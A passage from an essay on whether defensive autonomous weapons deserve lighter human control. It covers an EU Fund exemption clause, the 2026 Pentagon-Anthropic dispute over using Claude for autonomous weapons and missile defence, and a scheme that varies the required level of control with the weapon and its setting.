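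This makes the second part puzzling, because an interceptor aimed at missiles would have been eligible anyway. The legislators may have wanted to reassure the makers of air defences. Or they may have been thinking of defences against other countries' autonomous weapons, which would explain why they put countermeasures next to early warning. Either way, the clause changes very little.

The clause has a much larger effect if it covers weapons that the first part would otherwise exclude. If shooting down a crewed bomber counts as a strike against humans, a company that wants to develop an air-defence battery to do this with no possibility of human control could still get funding by calling it a countermeasure. The maker of an automatic border gun could try the same argument, although few people would call a machine gun a countermeasure.

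The wording does not settle which reading is right. It also refers to the purpose of the countermeasures but does not limit their range, their targets or the time available to a crew. The American exemption sets conditions on targets and the time available, so it is narrower, even though the US government opposes a treaty.

Even on the strictest reading, the regulation would not stop a European state from building a weapon with its own money, because it controls only the Fund's spending. A vague exception may be tolerable for officials who award grants, since they can ask a company what it intends to build and refuse if the answer worries them. But a ship's crew could not use the clause to decide whether to switch to automatic mode.

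### Anthropic and missile defence

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the armed forces could use Claude, the company's AI model. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

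In its statement of February 2026, Anthropic based its refusal on the unreliability of current AI and the lack of proper oversight, not on a difference between attack and defence. It defined fully autonomous weapons as those that take people out of the decision entirely, and conceded that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Its objection about reliability also applies to defensive uses, such as guarding a base.

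Pentagon officials used missile defence to challenge this position. The Washington Post reported that month that Emil Michael had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to a defence official, Amodei in effect told the Pentagon to call the company and work it out. An Anthropic spokesperson called this account "patently false" and said the company had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence.

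If the official was right, Anthropic was offering to consider exceptions one at a time, which would be useless in an attack that lasts minutes. If the spokesperson was right, the company had already given permission, and the two sides did not disagree about the missile example.

Neither account shows that Anthropic would have let Claude fire an interceptor by itself. A language model might help with missile defence by summarising warning reports or comparing plans, while officers and ordinary fire-control computers handled the launch. Anthropic could therefore allow Claude to be used in missile defence and still ban fully autonomous weapons, with no exception for defensive ones, because the ban concerns who makes the decision rather than the kind of work.

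The Pentagon did not describe its aims consistently either. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. In March, Michael recommended his automatic anti-drone laser. The two statements are consistent only if a person's decision to switch the laser on, hours before it fires, counts as human involvement.

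Michael had a fair point that a supplier can't foresee every emergency when it writes a contract, and that a commander shouldn't have to wonder during an attack whether the software's terms allow him to use it. But missile defence is an easy case, and it can't justify permission for everything else the Pentagon might lawfully do. The two sides could have written that case into the contract by specifying the target and setting, such as unmanned missiles heading towards the United States, and then argued about the drones.

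### Control that varies with the weapon

Some scholars would do this for every weapon. Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, set out such a scheme in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They argue that no single amount of human control suits all weapons, and that the amount should depend on the weapon and where its users operate it. They build on a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from most control to least:

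1. A person thinks about a target before starting any attack.
2. The computer suggests several targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. The computer chooses a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. The computer chooses a target, and a person has a limited time to stop the attack.
5. The computer chooses a target and attacks with no person involved.

A Phalanx in automatic mode is at the fourth level while the missile is far enough away for an officer to order the gun to hold fire, and practically at the fifth during the last two seconds.

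Amoroso and Tamburrini want the stricter levels of control to apply by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could then agree on a list of exceptions with lighter control, and some defensive weapons that fire at incoming projectiles are natural candidates. For each exception, states would have to be satisfied that people could still prevent failures that would make an attack indiscriminate, remain answerable for what happens, and make the decisions about human life themselves.

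A ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea does fairly well on all three, provided the captain checks for friendly aircraft before switching to automatic. A long-range battery firing at aircraft does much worse, since a mistake may kill hundreds of people and the crew may be the only ones who can catch it. The battery would have to stay at the third level or above.

Light control is also safe for the underwater drones that hunt listening buoys, even though they are attacking, so its safety doesn't come from being defensive. Defence matters because strict control does more harm when a weapon is defending. A navy can wait while a person approves each attack on a buoy, but a ship under missile attack may sink during the delay.

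One could therefore require both conditions, allowing lighter control only where it is safe and where people would die if the weapon had to wait for a human decision. This would keep the part of the defensive exception that most people care about, the anti-missile gun, and exclude the buoy-hunting drones until someone showed a need for them. But it would replace the general claim that machines may fire in defence with a test that each defensive weapon would have to pass. A sentry gun that fires by itself at intruders would fail because it leaves decisions about people's lives to a machine.

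The list would need to name settings as well as weapons. In 2003 Patriot would surely have been on it as a defence against ballistic missiles, and so would have been under lighter control in Iraq, where there were some 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. States could allow automatic fire only below a set ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles. Commanders can't know the ratio beforehand, but they know how many aircraft they are sending up and whether the enemy has been firing.

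Bode and Watts's worry applies to this scheme too, because each exception could make light supervision seem more normal. A published list would at least show which weapons were allowed light supervision and why, and states would have to agree before adding another. However, states are a long way from that kind of agreement, given that the members of the CCW could not accept the word "negotiate".

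A government can order different levels of human control for different situations without waiting for a treaty. The US Army already does this with Patriot, which it keeps in manual mode against aircraft but typically not against missiles. Those orders protect a jet only if the computers correctly classify it as an aircraft. A limit based on friendly air traffic would not depend on that classification.
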